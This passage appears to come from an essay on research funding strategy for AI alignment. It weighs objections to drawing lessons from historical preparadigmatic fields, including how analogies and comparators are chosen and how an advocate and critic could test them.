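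This objection is right for some lessons. In the simulations, communities with fewer links took much longer to settle on a method. Under a short deadline, they might not reach a decision in time, so the advice to limit communication would be bad however mature the field was. Competition has also made some teams secretive, which already limits communication between them, and a funder who limited it further would be adding to a restriction of unknown size.

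The three questions can cover this, because a deadline or secrecy can replace maturity in the second one. But the question about a shared measure is still needed, because more time or access to each other's models would not help two schools that score the same experiment differently.

Another objection is that the word "preparadigmatic" becomes useless once people compare the features directly. If a funder already knows that a subfield has no agreed measure of success, that its basic objects are in doubt and that outsiders cannot judge its results, calling the subfield preparadigmatic adds no information.

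The label would still be useful if these features usually occurred together, because a funder who had observed one could infer the others. Kuhn thought that scientists acquire theory, methods and standards together, and TsviBT argued that fields without a good paradigm have enough in common to affect how people should work in them. But the histories contain clear exceptions. AI researchers agreed on benchmarks without agreeing about intelligence, and electricians agreed on how to measure forces before they agreed on how many fluids there were. So the objection seems mostly correct. The label may remind people to ask about standards, but they should not base a decision on it when they can examine the features themselves.

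The most awkward objection is that people choose comparators to suit their conclusions. Someone who thinks present methods are adequate can mention steam engines, and someone who expects disaster can mention alchemy. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theoretical arguments, illustrated by parables and analogies, where readers would expect evidence. The three have a stake in the dispute, since their essay opens by describing critics who say the trio's work will destroy the world. But their complaint also applies to optimists who argue by analogy with bridges.

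A badly chosen comparator can mislead researchers for a long time. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, and for years they searched spectra for the patterns a tuning fork would produce. Quantum theory later showed that atomic spectra have a different explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a misleading analogy can also survive indefinitely, because researchers start to produce data that fit it. This could happen in alignment if funders took speech recognition as their model and paid mainly for work on problems where progress can be scored.

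Writing down the mechanism before choosing the field makes it harder to pick a convenient comparator, but does not prevent it. Two people who disagree about sparse autoencoders could each have reasons for filling in the interpretability column of the table differently. Bartha designed his conditions around an exchange between an advocate and a critic of an analogy, and a funder could organise one. The advocate would state the mechanism and its helping factors, and somebody from a rival school would try to name a difference between the fields that would stop the mechanism from working. If the critic succeeds, the lesson may still justify a small trial. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory. He did not know whether lightning was also attracted to metal points, but he thought it probable and called for an experiment.
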